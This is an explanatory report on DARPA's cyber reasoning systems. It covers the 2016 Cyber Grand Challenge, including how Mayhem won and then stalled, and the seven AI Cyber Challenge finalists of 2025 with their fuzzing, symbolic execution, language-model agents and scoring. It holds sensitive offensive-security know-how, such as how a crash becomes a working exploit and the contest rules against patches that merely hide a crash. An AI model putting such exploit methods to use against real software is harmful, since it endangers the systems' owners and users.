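# DARPA's Cyber Reasoning System: the term, the 2016 and 2025 contests, and its use as a capability threshold

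## What DARPA meant by a cyber reasoning system

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a machine that finds vulnerabilities in software, proves that they are real and patches them, with no human help while it runs. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. A patch is a change to the program meant to remove the flaw without breaking what the program does. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, introduced the term with the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest between such machines that it announced in October 2013 and finished in August 2016. DARPA used the term again for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US health research agency.

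### How people find and fix a vulnerability

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies the name in without checking its length. A 200-byte name will overwrite whatever is stored after those 64 bytes. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to take control of it.

An analyst looking for such a flaw reads the source code or, if only the compiled program is available, works backwards from the machine instructions (reverse engineering). The analyst then builds an input that triggers the flaw, called the proof of vulnerability. The patch in this case is a line or two that rejects long names. After patching, the analyst reruns the proof to check that it fails and runs the program's ordinary tests to check that they still pass. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) calls this "an artisan process"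 that often takes skilled people weeks or months for one problem.

Two techniques automate part of the search. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Each run takes little computation, but random inputs rarely meet narrow conditions. If the program reaches the flaw only when 3x + 7 = 1,000, where x is a 32-bit number, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries. Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown, collects the conditions along the path to the flaw, and passes them to an equation solver, which immediately returns 331. But every branch in a program can double the number of paths, so large programs have too many for symbolic execution to handle.

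Both techniques were in use well before 2013, and DARPA listed them among the tools that already helped analysts. DARPA wanted a machine that combined such tools and did the whole job.

### Where the term comes from

When DARPA (2013) announced the contest in a press release on 22 October 2013, it wrote of "fully automatic network defense systems" and "unmanned systems", not cyber reasoning systems. The earliest dated document with the full term is a list of frequently asked questions that DARPA (2014) kept for competitors and first issued on 7 November 2013. Its second question is about what a "Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)" has to do when it patches. The published copy dates from October 2014, but the change log lists no edits to that question after the first issue.

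DARPA's definition of a cyber reasoning system was public by 27 November 2013, in an amended call for research proposals whose text the website beSpacific reproduced. The Federal Register notice, DARPA's *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013), followed on 30 December and uses the term in the plural.

The term is probably as old as the contest. The question from 7 November refers to the contest's rules, so a first version existed by then. SiliconANGLE's *DARPA Offers Up $2M Cash Prize* (2013), a news story published two days after the announcement, quotes DARPA on "a cyber system capable of reasoning about software", and the same words appear in the rules. This report cites the third version of the rules, from November 2014, whose change log lists only two extended deadlines.

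### What the definition covers

DARPA wrote that competitors would combine existing tools into an "unmanned Cyber Reasoning System". Working on its own, the system had to reason about "novel program flaws", prove that flaws existed in networked applications and devise effective defences.

To make the targets "novel", DARPA commissioned compiled programs with planted flaws, called challenge binaries, and supplied them without source code. They ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest and made incompatible with all other software. They also followed no known network protocol, so a machine had to work out how to communicate with each one, though DARPA provided samples of recorded traffic for some programs in the qualifying round. DARPA set these restrictions so that whatever information a machine had about its targets during an event would have come from automatic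 reasoning.

DARPA declined to define a flaw formally. Instead, it counted a flaw as proven when an input sent over the network had an effect that the organisers' instruments could detect. In the qualifying round, a crash of the kind that memory corruption causes was enough. The final set a much harder test that required something close to a working attack. A machine had to either divert the target program to an address agreed with the referee's software, with a second agreed value in one of the processor's registers, or read out a value from a specified part of the program's memory.

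DARPA was least strict about the defence. Asked whether a system had to isolate and remove the flaw or could field any secure replacement for the program, DARPA answered that it would judge replacements on availability, correct function and the mitigation of flaws, and that it had no requirements for how a system produced them. A replacement that left the faulty code in place behind a guard could therefore score as well as one that repaired it, as long as no attack got through.

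The rules divide the task into five "Areas of Excellence". The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013) listed all five in its December 2013 summary of the rules.

| Area of Excellence | What the system had to do | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous analysis | Work out what a piece of software does | Qualifying and final |
| Autonomous patching | Fix security flaws in it | Qualifying and final |
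| Autonomous vulnerability scanning | Build inputs that prove flaws in programs run by competitors | Qualifying and final |
| Autonomous service resiliency | Keep the programs available and working as intended | Qualifying and final |
| Autonomous network defense | Find and block attacks on flaws from a security device on the network | Final only |

The first area is the closest to "reasoning", but it had no score of its own. The scoring method that DARPA published in March 2014 multiplied three numbers for each program: one for service resiliency, one for patching (with network defence added in the final) and one for proofs. A machine's understanding counted only through its effect on these numbers.

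Although the contest was about defence, the machines attacked their rivals to test the security of the rivals' software. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is secure, so a referee cannot simply certify the winner's software. In slides from November 2013, DARPA's programme manager Mike Walker gave "consensus evaluation" as the solution. In the final, each machine's replacement programs would go to all its rivals, and the rivals' failure to break them would be the evidence that they were secure.

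*DARPA Announces Grand Challenge for Automated Cyber-Defense* (Lemos, 2013) reports an early objection from Michael Davis of the security firm CounterTack. He said that the scheme missed "the largest part of the problem: the attacker", and that it should concentrate on detecting bad behaviour on systems. Davis was right about the scope. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password exploits no program flaw, so a machine could fully meet DARPA's definition without detecting the intrusion. That limits what a cyber reasoning system is useful for, but it is hardly a fault in the definition.

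### What had to be automatic, and what people supplied

DARPA's "Full Automation Requirement" barred human assistance "in any cyber reasoning processes" during the qualifying event and the final, and gave reverse engineering and writing patches as examples. A team that broke the rule faced disqualification. DARPA kept its methods of checking secret so that nobody could plan around them.

The ban applied only while an event was running. Before that, people designed and built the systems, and DARPA refused to dictate which automated approaches they used. They could also tune the systems on sample programs and in two practice rounds, after which they could look up their submissions' scores.

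People working for DARPA wrote the target programs in C-family languages for one type of processor and planted memory-corruption flaws in them, starting from a published list of 39 flaw categories. Each program's author had to supply a patched version that passed the same tests and resisted the organisers' own proofs of vulnerability. Every target therefore had at least one flaw that a person knew how to fix, which isn't guaranteed outside a contest.

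### The pass marks

The qualifying event was to involve more than 100 challenge binaries. To score above zero, DARPA required a system to mitigate a flaw in at least one of them while keeping some of the program's function. The March 2014 scoring method shows how this worked. For each program,

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the replacement failed tests, grew too large or ran too slowly. Evaluation was 2 if the system had proved a flaw in the original and 1 if it had not. Security was

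1 + (reference + consensus) / 2

where "reference" is the share of DARPA's own proofs that the replacement blocked, and "consensus" is 1 if no competitor's proof worked against it and 0 otherwise. If the replacement blocked none of DARPA's proofs, security was zero. A perfect repair with no proof thus earned 2 points, a perfect repair with a proof earned 4, and a proof without a repair earned nothing.

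The scoring method for the final was more lenient in this respect, because the security score could not fall below 1. A machine that only kept the original, flawed program running would still earn points.

To reach the final, a team needed a top-ranking score above zero and an acceptable technical paper, and had to demonstrate its machine to visiting DARPA staff, who brought their own programs for it to analyse. Finalists then faced three trials. In the first, the machine had to put a program into service without disrupting it. In the second, it also had to stop attacks from a simulated opponent, and in the third it had to trigger a flaw in the opponent's copy of the program. The trials tested whether a machine could work with the contest's network, not whether it met the definition of a cyber reasoning system. DARPA gave out the programs beforehand and let teams prepare patches and attacks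 by hand, so the trials were the only part of the contest in which automated analysis was not compulsory.

None of these marks refers to human performance, although DARPA's stated ambition was "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts". The rules rank entrants against each other and do not specify what score an expert would reach on the same programs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the contest's official archive, describes the metrics as the same ones used to rate human analysts, but using the same metrics does not set a human-level threshold.

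Walker does not seem to have expected the first machines to outreason experts. In *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk about the contest's first year, he said that the first generation would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks. His model was chess, in which computers had played tournaments among themselves since 1970, long before Deep Blue. The 2013 slides trace that history and propose a similar league for security machines. After the final, he described the primary goal in a DARPA statement (2016) as "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible.

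### How the AI Cyber Challenge changed the term

For the second contest, DARPA kept the name and much of the earlier wording. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) repeats the aim of "effective, integrated automation of cyber reasoning tasks" and requires each system to be "entirely autonomous". DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) contains no new one-sentence definition. Its closest equivalent is a condition that teams develop their systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in the challenges, and get written clearance for any system with another mission.

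The 2025 contest gave cyber reasoning systems a very different task. They received source code from real open-source projects instead of compiled programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winners, Team Atlanta, contrasts this with the "contrived computer architecture" of the first contest.

The organisers planted synthetic vulnerabilities in some of these projects, but a system could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw that the maintainers did not yet know about. The Areas of Excellence changed to fit this contest and no longer include network defence or attacks on rivals. The 2023 draft lists six areas, including the size of the software, the range of programming languages and whether human maintainers would accept a patch, and the final version lists eight.

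The 2025 contest still used rivals' proofs to test patches. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch had to stop every input that any finalist or the organisers had found for the same vulnerability. The contest kept consensus evaluation, although the machines no longer attacked each other's computers.

The 2025 final set a lower standard of proof than the 2016 final in one respect. DARPA defined a vulnerability in 2025 as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. A crash had been enough in the 2015 qualifying round, but not in the 2016 final. The organisers also supplied the harnesses, so the systems did not have to discover where input enters a program. Challenges without harnesses were included for research and were not scored.

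The standard for repairs rose, and a patch now had to change the source code to remove the vulnerability while preserving the intended function. DARPA ruled out "unrealistic patches that hide an issue". In its example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash but would not be a reasonable fix. Automatic tests cannot catch every such patch, and *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair for the contest, notes that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand afterwards.

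DARPA kept the ban on human help almost unchanged, cutting off each team's access to its system when a round opened. But the systems could now use commercial large language models, which contain a great deal of knowledge from human writing and code. In the first contest, DARPA had worked to make prior knowledge of the targets useless. That was impossible now that the targets were well-known open-source projects, so DARPA banned particular shortcuts instead, such as using models that work as lookup tables of known flaws, or comparing the challenge code with a team's own copy.

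According to DARPA, a system could win a prize only if its score ranked among the top, was above zero, and beat a baseline of the best publicly available technology. As before, the contest set no human-level threshold. The newer sense of the term has since spread beyond DARPA. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a student contest modelled on AIxCC, requires a system that finds a crashing input on its own and produces a patch that fixes the bug "rather than hiding a single crash".

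## Mayhem and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final

DARPA held the qualifying round on 3 June 2015. The University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that 104 teams entered in 2014 and 28 reached this round. Each machine received 131 compiled programs and had 24 hours to return patched versions and inputs that crashed the originals. Together the machines found flaws in more than 99 of the programs, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate, which then organised the hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference.

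Finding flaws did not guarantee a place in the final. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine had found vulnerabilities in 65 programs and rewritten 94, but it came ninth and only seven teams qualified. Mechanical Phish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, qualified after crashing 42 programs and protecting 49. Its builders, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, recall in *Mechanical Phish* (2018) that one of the teams with the most crashes missed the final because its patches performed badly. That team was probably Trail of Bits.

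The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and lasted almost ten hours. Seven machines played capture the flag, a game in which each side defends its own copies of a set of programs and attacks everyone else's copies. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and kept the machines off any outside network. People could monitor and restart their machines during the qualifier, but could only watch during the final.

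DARPA used 82 new programs over 96 rounds, usually 15 at a time. A machine could replace any of its programs with a patched version, but its rivals then received that version and could search it for remaining flaws.

The programs ran on DECREE, short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment. DECREE has only seven system calls, the requests through which a program sends data, receives it or obtains memory, while Linux has more than 300. Having fewer calls simplifies symbolic execution, because the builders of a tool have to model the effect of each one.

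### Why a patch could cost more than the flaw

The organisers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out how they scored the final. They again multiplied availability, security and evaluation, but now for each program in each round. Availability, still between 0 and 1, was the lower of two numbers, one for how many functional tests the program passed and one for how much extra memory, time or file space it used. The organisers ignored overheads of up to 5%. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy that round, and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was

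1 + (rivals successfully attacked) / 6

DARPA multiplied the result by 100. Suppose, then, that a machine has to choose what to do with one program:

| Situation in one round | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Original program, no successful attack | 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 | 200 |
| Original program, a rival proves the flaw | 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Patch stops every attack but cuts availability to 0.4 | 0.4 × 2 × 1 × 100 | 80 |
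| Patch stops every attack at no cost, and the machine breaks three rivals' copies | 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 | 300 |
| Round in which a new patch goes in | 0 × 2 × 1 × 100 | 0 |

The slow patch in the third row is worse than leaving the flaw unpatched, even though it works. The last row reflects another rule, under which a program scored zero for availability in the round when a machine replaced it. The organisers wanted to simulate the harm from downtime and give rivals time to inspect the patch.

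That lost round made even a perfect patch risky. With ten rounds left, an unpatched program earns 2,000 points if nobody attacks it and 1,000 if rivals break it in every round. A flawless patch earns 1,800 in either case, so it scores higher only if rivals would have broken the original in more than two rounds.

Teams had to make this calculation without knowing exactly how much a slow patch would lower their score. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues complain that DARPA kept the full penalty formula secret to prevent gaming. They say this made it very hard for the machines to make sensible decisions, since nobody could adjust them during play.

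### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an earlier version that already produced a working exploit for every bug it reported. For the contest, the team also had to build a system that could repair programs and run the whole process without human help. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), by Brumley, the company's chief executive, explains how the system worked.

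Mayhem first translated a program's machine code into an intermediate representation, a form better suited to analysis. It then searched for crashes by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. The symbolic executor often found an input that would reach a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer, which varied it until the program crashed. Mayhem also searched around crashes it had already found, since one bug often has others nearby.

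Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of the bugs Mayhem found, and symbolic execution for 33%. Brumley warns that these figures don't measure each technique's worth, because the fuzzer often succeeded only after the symbolic executor had got it past an obstacle. His team had first looked for the best single technique and concluded that this was a mistake.

The next step turned a crash into a proof that met the final's stricter standard. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give a simple example from Mechanical Phish, which also used symbolic execution for this. A function sets aside 20 bytes for a name, and a longer name overwrites the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. Tracing the crash symbolically shows that this address now equals bytes 21 to 24 of the input. The machine then requires the first 20 bytes to contain the attacker's code and the next four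 to contain that code's address. An equation solver produces the exploit, an input that meets both conditions.

To defend a program, Mayhem rewrote its compiled code in two ways. It hardened the program by adding general protections, whether or not it had found a flaw. One such protection is a stack canary, a value placed next to a return address so that the program can detect an overwrite and stop. Mayhem also inserted safety checks at the spots where it had found bugs.

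Mayhem began generating regression tests as soon as a program arrived. It replayed them against each candidate patch to check that the program still worked and had not become too slow, then used the measurements to pick the best candidate.

Mayhem still had to decide whether to deploy the patch. Brumley writes that if a patch added about 5% overhead, keeping the buggy original could be better unless someone seemed to be attacking it. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast by Vamosi, team captain Alex Rebert described the signals Mayhem used. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so patching made sense. A crash in Mayhem's own copy of the program was also a warning. The team also sent rivals inputs that caused crashes but did not prove a vulnerability, hoping they would react to the crashes by wasting a round on a patch.

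Xandra, from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, combined the same two search techniques. It also made unusual use of the recorded network traffic that DARPA supplied, replaying it to reach code that random inputs would miss. Mechanical Phish's patches applied general hardening without using information about a particular flaw, and it deployed them as soon as they performed well enough.

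### The result, and Mayhem's failure

DARPA (2016) confirmed the next morning that Mayhem had won the $2 million first prize. Xandra won $1 million and Mechanical Phish $750,000. The scores below come from the contest data, which the security researcher fuzyll analysed round by round in *the only winning move* (2016). The ranks come from the University of Virginia.

| System | Final score | Defence rank | Offence rank | Availability rank |
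|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Partway through the final, Mayhem's builders noticed that it had stopped submitting patches and proofs. They asked DARPA to let them reboot it, but DARPA refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said that an audit had found no fault in the hardware or the contest software, so the rule of full autonomy required DARPA to let Mayhem fail. The builders never established the cause. Officials told them that Mayhem was trying to submit work for rounds that had already finished, so their best guess is that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it.

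fuzyll puts the idle period at about the last 30 rounds, but Mayhem's advantage had gone well before that. In the first 38 rounds it outscored an imaginary machine that did nothing by 11,927 points. In none of the remaining 58 did it outscore that machine. Yet its lead over Xandra only shrank from 8,829 points to 8,006, because its rivals were paying for patches while few attacks succeeded. Mayhem won by playing very well early on and then, by accident, following a good strategy for a quiet game.

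A machine that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 by fuzyll's estimate, enough for third place. The estimate assumes that any proof that worked against a rival would also have worked against the original program, and it leaves out proofs that failed only because every rival had patched. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated 255,678, also enough for third place. They also calculated that Mechanical Phish would have won with 271,506 if it had patched only the programs for which it had an exploit.

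fuzyll blames the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the machines for this, and considers the game's design sound. I​n the qualifier, though, a machine that returned the original programs would have scored zero, because DARPA tested every replacement with its own proofs. Price and colleagues accept that doing so again in the final might have encouraged more defence and shown the machines' patching better.

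### How many flaws the machines proved, and how well they repaired them

The machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. Price and colleagues give this figure, as does their co-author Chris Eagle in a mailing-list message (Eagle, 2017). *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), which shares several authors with the Mechanical Phish article, gives 20 of 87 vulnerable challenges in its background section. The 87 seems to be a slip, since the paper's introduction gives 20 of 82.

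Most of the proven flaws were stack overflows, like the example above. Eagle counted only one legitimate success against the heap, the area from which programs obtain memory as they run. In at least five of the 20 programs, the machines found flaws that had not been planted for the contest. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs, and the next best machine exploited 11.

The quality of the repairs is harder to judge. No machine proved a flaw in the other 62 programs, although each contained at least one, so their patches were never tested against an attack known to work. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. This is only mildly reassuring, because the machines also missed most of the flaws that DARPA planted.

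The organisers had also hoped for targeted repairs, so they penalised overhead partly to discourage general hardening, which can leave a flaw in place while making it harder to exploit. But the programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could ruin a score, so DARPA padded each one with an unused PDF file and code that processed it. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding and use the freed space for hardening. Price and colleagues concluded that limits on overhead cannot force teams to use targeted patches on small programs.

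### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest began the next day. Its organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, had invited the winning machine and rebuilt the contest around DECREE and DARPA's game format so that a machine could take part. Walker said that anything but last place for the machine "would be shocking".

Mayhem came last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) from Carnegie Mellon, according to the official results (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

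The match was a poor test of full autonomy. Players recall in Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that the contest supplied recorded traffic with the sender and receiver swapped. People spotted the error and worked around it, but Mayhem could not interpret the data, which put it at a disadvantage. Mayhem also had human help, because the organisers had relaxed the rules to allow it, and Rebert spent much of one night correcting the problem. Mayhem finished last, and because of that help it was no longer acting as a cyber reasoning system by DARPA's definition.

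The programs were also much harder than those in the final, and there were only about a dozen of them, so Mayhem's ability to work on many programs at once was less of an advantage. PPP's George Hotz found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but while he was still working out how to exploit it, Mayhem used the same bug to attack PPP. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, partly because its members knew that Mayhem, unlike human rivals, would not hide a back door in them.

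### Was DECREE too simple?

The easiest criticism of the final is that its targets hardly resembled real software. Besides being limited to seven system calls, the programs were small and usually had one purpose each, and nearly all the qualifier's programs were compiled without optimisation, which makes machine code easier to analyse. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues do not dispute this. They compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which was held in a desert, and say the contest's machines would perform poorly on real software, just as those cars would have in a city.

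Defenders of DECREE say it spared teams the tedious work of modelling a full operating system, so they could concentrate on analysis. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* adds that DECREE was also safer, because a machine built for it would be useless if it escaped into the outside world. DECREE did not limit how complicated a program could be, and DARPA's programs for it included games, web servers and design software. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker compared the contest to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also did not go very far.

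Mayhem had already found flaws in real software. Brumley reports an earlier study in which it examined 37,391 programs from the Debian version of Linux for about five minutes each, found 13,875 new bugs, and produced 250 exploits that gave an attacker a command shell. There is no comparable evidence that these machines could repair real software. The Mechanical Phish team later used its patching tool on programs from other contests, but did not think it suitable for large, real-world ones. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that the machines could patch software in general.

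### What human helpers could add

*Rise of the HaCRS* makes a deeper objection, which would apply on any operating system. Fuzzing and symbolic execution can reach new code, but they work without any model of what a program is for. In a chess program, symbolic execution might find how to change the result of one comparison, whereas a person can try to win the game and so reach code that runs only after a win. Equations can also become too hard to solve, and conditions that an input has met early in a run can block the changes needed later.

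"Rise of the HaCRS" argues that a machine should stay in charge of the analysis but give people small, well-defined jobs when it gets stuck. The paper calls this a human-assisted cyber reasoning system, or HaCRS. The researchers built one from Mechanical Phish's bug-finding component and tested it on 85 of DARPA's programs that people could operate by typing text. For the test, they hired just over 300 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and recruited five computer science undergraduates.

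Each worker saw a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions and suggested inputs. The worker had to make the program do something new, but did not have to look for bugs. The machine then used the worker's input as a starting point for fuzzing. Spending on workers came to about $2,000 across all the experiments.

| Method | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
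|---|---|---|
| People alone, including the students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzing | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

Adding human workers to the fully automatic system raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56, an increase of about 55%. The workers found almost nothing by themselves, so the gain came from combining their work with the automatic analysis. One program took pizza orders and required the crust, cheese and toppings in that order. Because the workers already knew how to order a pizza, they reached 52% of its code, compared with 19% for automatic analysis.

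Some of this advantage comes from the choice of programs, because the study left out those that people could not easily operate. On the six remaining programs that needed technical knowledge but had little everyday meaning, adding people to fuzzing and symbolic execution raised the median share of code reached from 42% to 49%, but the number of programs crashed stayed at three. The study counted crashes, the standard of the 2015 qualifier, and did not test whether human help led to more working exploits or better patches.

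Brumley argues for full autonomy because human effort cannot keep up with the amount of new software. HaCRS partly answers this argument, because untrained workers are far easier to find than security experts, and the system can run without them, though it then finds less. However, it drops the ban on human help during a run, which was central to DARPA's definition. Shellphish had already tried a version of this at DEF CON, where its machine, Mechanical Phish, used inputs from the human players. The machine produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found, and the team finished tenth.

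## The seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC began with 42 teams, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. DARPA announced the winner of the final on 8 August 2025, during DEF CON. The scored round took place earlier, and *ATLANTIS* dates it to 26 June. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven systems, analysed the organisers' database of results and questioned every team. Several of these researchers had also helped to build the winning system.

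The scored round lasted about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. All seven teams received the same 53 challenge projects, copies of open-source programs in C or Java. The smallest, an image library, had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organisers scored 48 of the projects, which together contained 63 planted flaws.

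### The four tasks and their points

The organisers modelled the tasks on the routine of a software project. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program for flaws, as developers might before a release. In a delta scan, it had six hours to look for flaws that a particular change to the code had introduced.

The third task was to review alerts like those produced by static analysers, which look for suspicious code without running it. Many of their alerts are false. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, eight of them genuine. The fourth task was to link all the findings about one vulnerability in a single report, called a bundle.

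| Submission | Task | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Full or delta scan | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Full or delta scan | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on an alert | Alert review | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Linked report | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. One vulnerability could earn at most 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16 points, a total possible only if the organisers had issued a genuine alert about it.

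Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline, so a patch worth 6 points at the start was worth 3 at the end. Teams could revise bundles until the deadline without losing points for lateness.

Wrong submissions reduced the score for the whole challenge:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)

A system could guess fairly often without losing much of its score. It lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were, and 13% if only 40% were. These figures match a penalty equal to the error rate raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06, and 0.6⁴ is about 0.13).

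### How Atlantis worked

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Their system, Atlantis, started a separate manager program for each challenge so a failure in one would not stop the others. Each manager compiled several versions of the target to suit different tools. It then divided the available money, allotting a quarter of the language-model budget to patching and nearly all the rest to finding flaws.

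To find flaws in C programs, Atlantis ran three established fuzzers side by side, because each does well on different targets. The fuzzers shared any input that reached new code. Language models identified the input format a harness required and wrote Python scripts to generate suitable inputs. Atlantis also used a form of symbolic execution, as Mayhem had in 2016.

Atlantis also searched for flaws by starting from the source code, using agents, which are language models that can run tools and decide what to do next from the results. Some agents looked for suspicious code. One then tried to build an input that reached it, and another tried to make that input trigger the flaw. Atlantis passed inputs that failed to the fuzzers, since one that almost worked might need only a small change.

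When an input caused a crash, the manager ran it again in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also tried the input on the old version of the program, because pre-existing flaws earned nothing. It discarded duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions running at the time of a crash. It then submitted the proof and requested a patch.

Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs, including two existing open-source coding tools, and stopped once one produced a valid patch. A valid patch had to compile, stop the proof of the flaw from working and pass the project's own tests. A language model also judged whether the patch fixed the cause of the flaw. Atlantis tested the patch against further proofs before submitting it, and bundled it with the proof of the flaw it fixed.

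The team's incomplete logs show that Atlantis's bug-finding tools produced 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed the organisers' automatic check. Atlantis had 43 correct proofs in the official results, after the organisers had removed duplicates and reviewed submissions by hand.

### Buttercup, RoboDuck and the other four

Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers broke each job into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. To write a patch, one agent found the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the code, and a fourth studied any failure and suggested corrections. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models, believing mid-range ones were good enough for small, well-defined jobs. But Buttercup sent its models more text than any other finalist did, so its language-model bill of about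 $21,000 was second only to Atlantis's.

RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave its agents much more control. It was built around a list of suspected flaws, which agents filtered and tried to prove and patch. To rank these flaws with little computation, it used the probability a language model assigned to its own answer. RoboDuck could also patch a flaw it had not proved, but it waited at least 45 minutes before doing so and took into account how well its other patches had done.

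The two systems also handled alerts differently. Buttercup confirmed an alert only if it had a matching proof, so it answered one of the 13. RoboDuck initially rejected any alert that matched nothing on its list, then changed its answer if new evidence appeared.

Of the other four finalists, FuzzingBrain consisted largely of independent scripts that tried 23 different strategies, and language models had written over 90% of its code. Shellphish, the team that built Mechanical Phish, entered Artiphishell, which had 53 components and covered the widest range of techniques. BugBuster relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models mainly to supply inputs and write patches. Lacrosse used several language models in parallel or as substitutes for one another.

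The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. The patch column leaves out duplicates.

| System | Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
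| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

### What the systems found, and what it cost

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. No single system came close to finding 54. *ATLANTIS* gives the number of planted flaws as 70 because DARPA originally reported that figure and later corrected it.

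| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. Some of the increase in patching since the semifinal may come from a rule change. In the semifinal, a system got credit for patching a flaw only if it had proved the flaw itself, and the final dropped this condition.

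The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and said that teams had supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, with 12 patched. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its figure on the day it announced the winner and counted flaws that were being disclosed to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later counted every distinct flaw in the contest data. In 14 of their 25 cases, a Java program ran out of memory or stack space. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether several such crashes are one flaw and whether a particular crash is a security problem.

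DARPA reports that teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch but does not say when it started timing. Zhang and colleagues found that the average patch arrived 24% of the way through a task, or almost an hour and a half into a delta scan and nearly three hours into a full scan. DARPA may have timed patches from the discovery of a flaw rather than from the start of the task.

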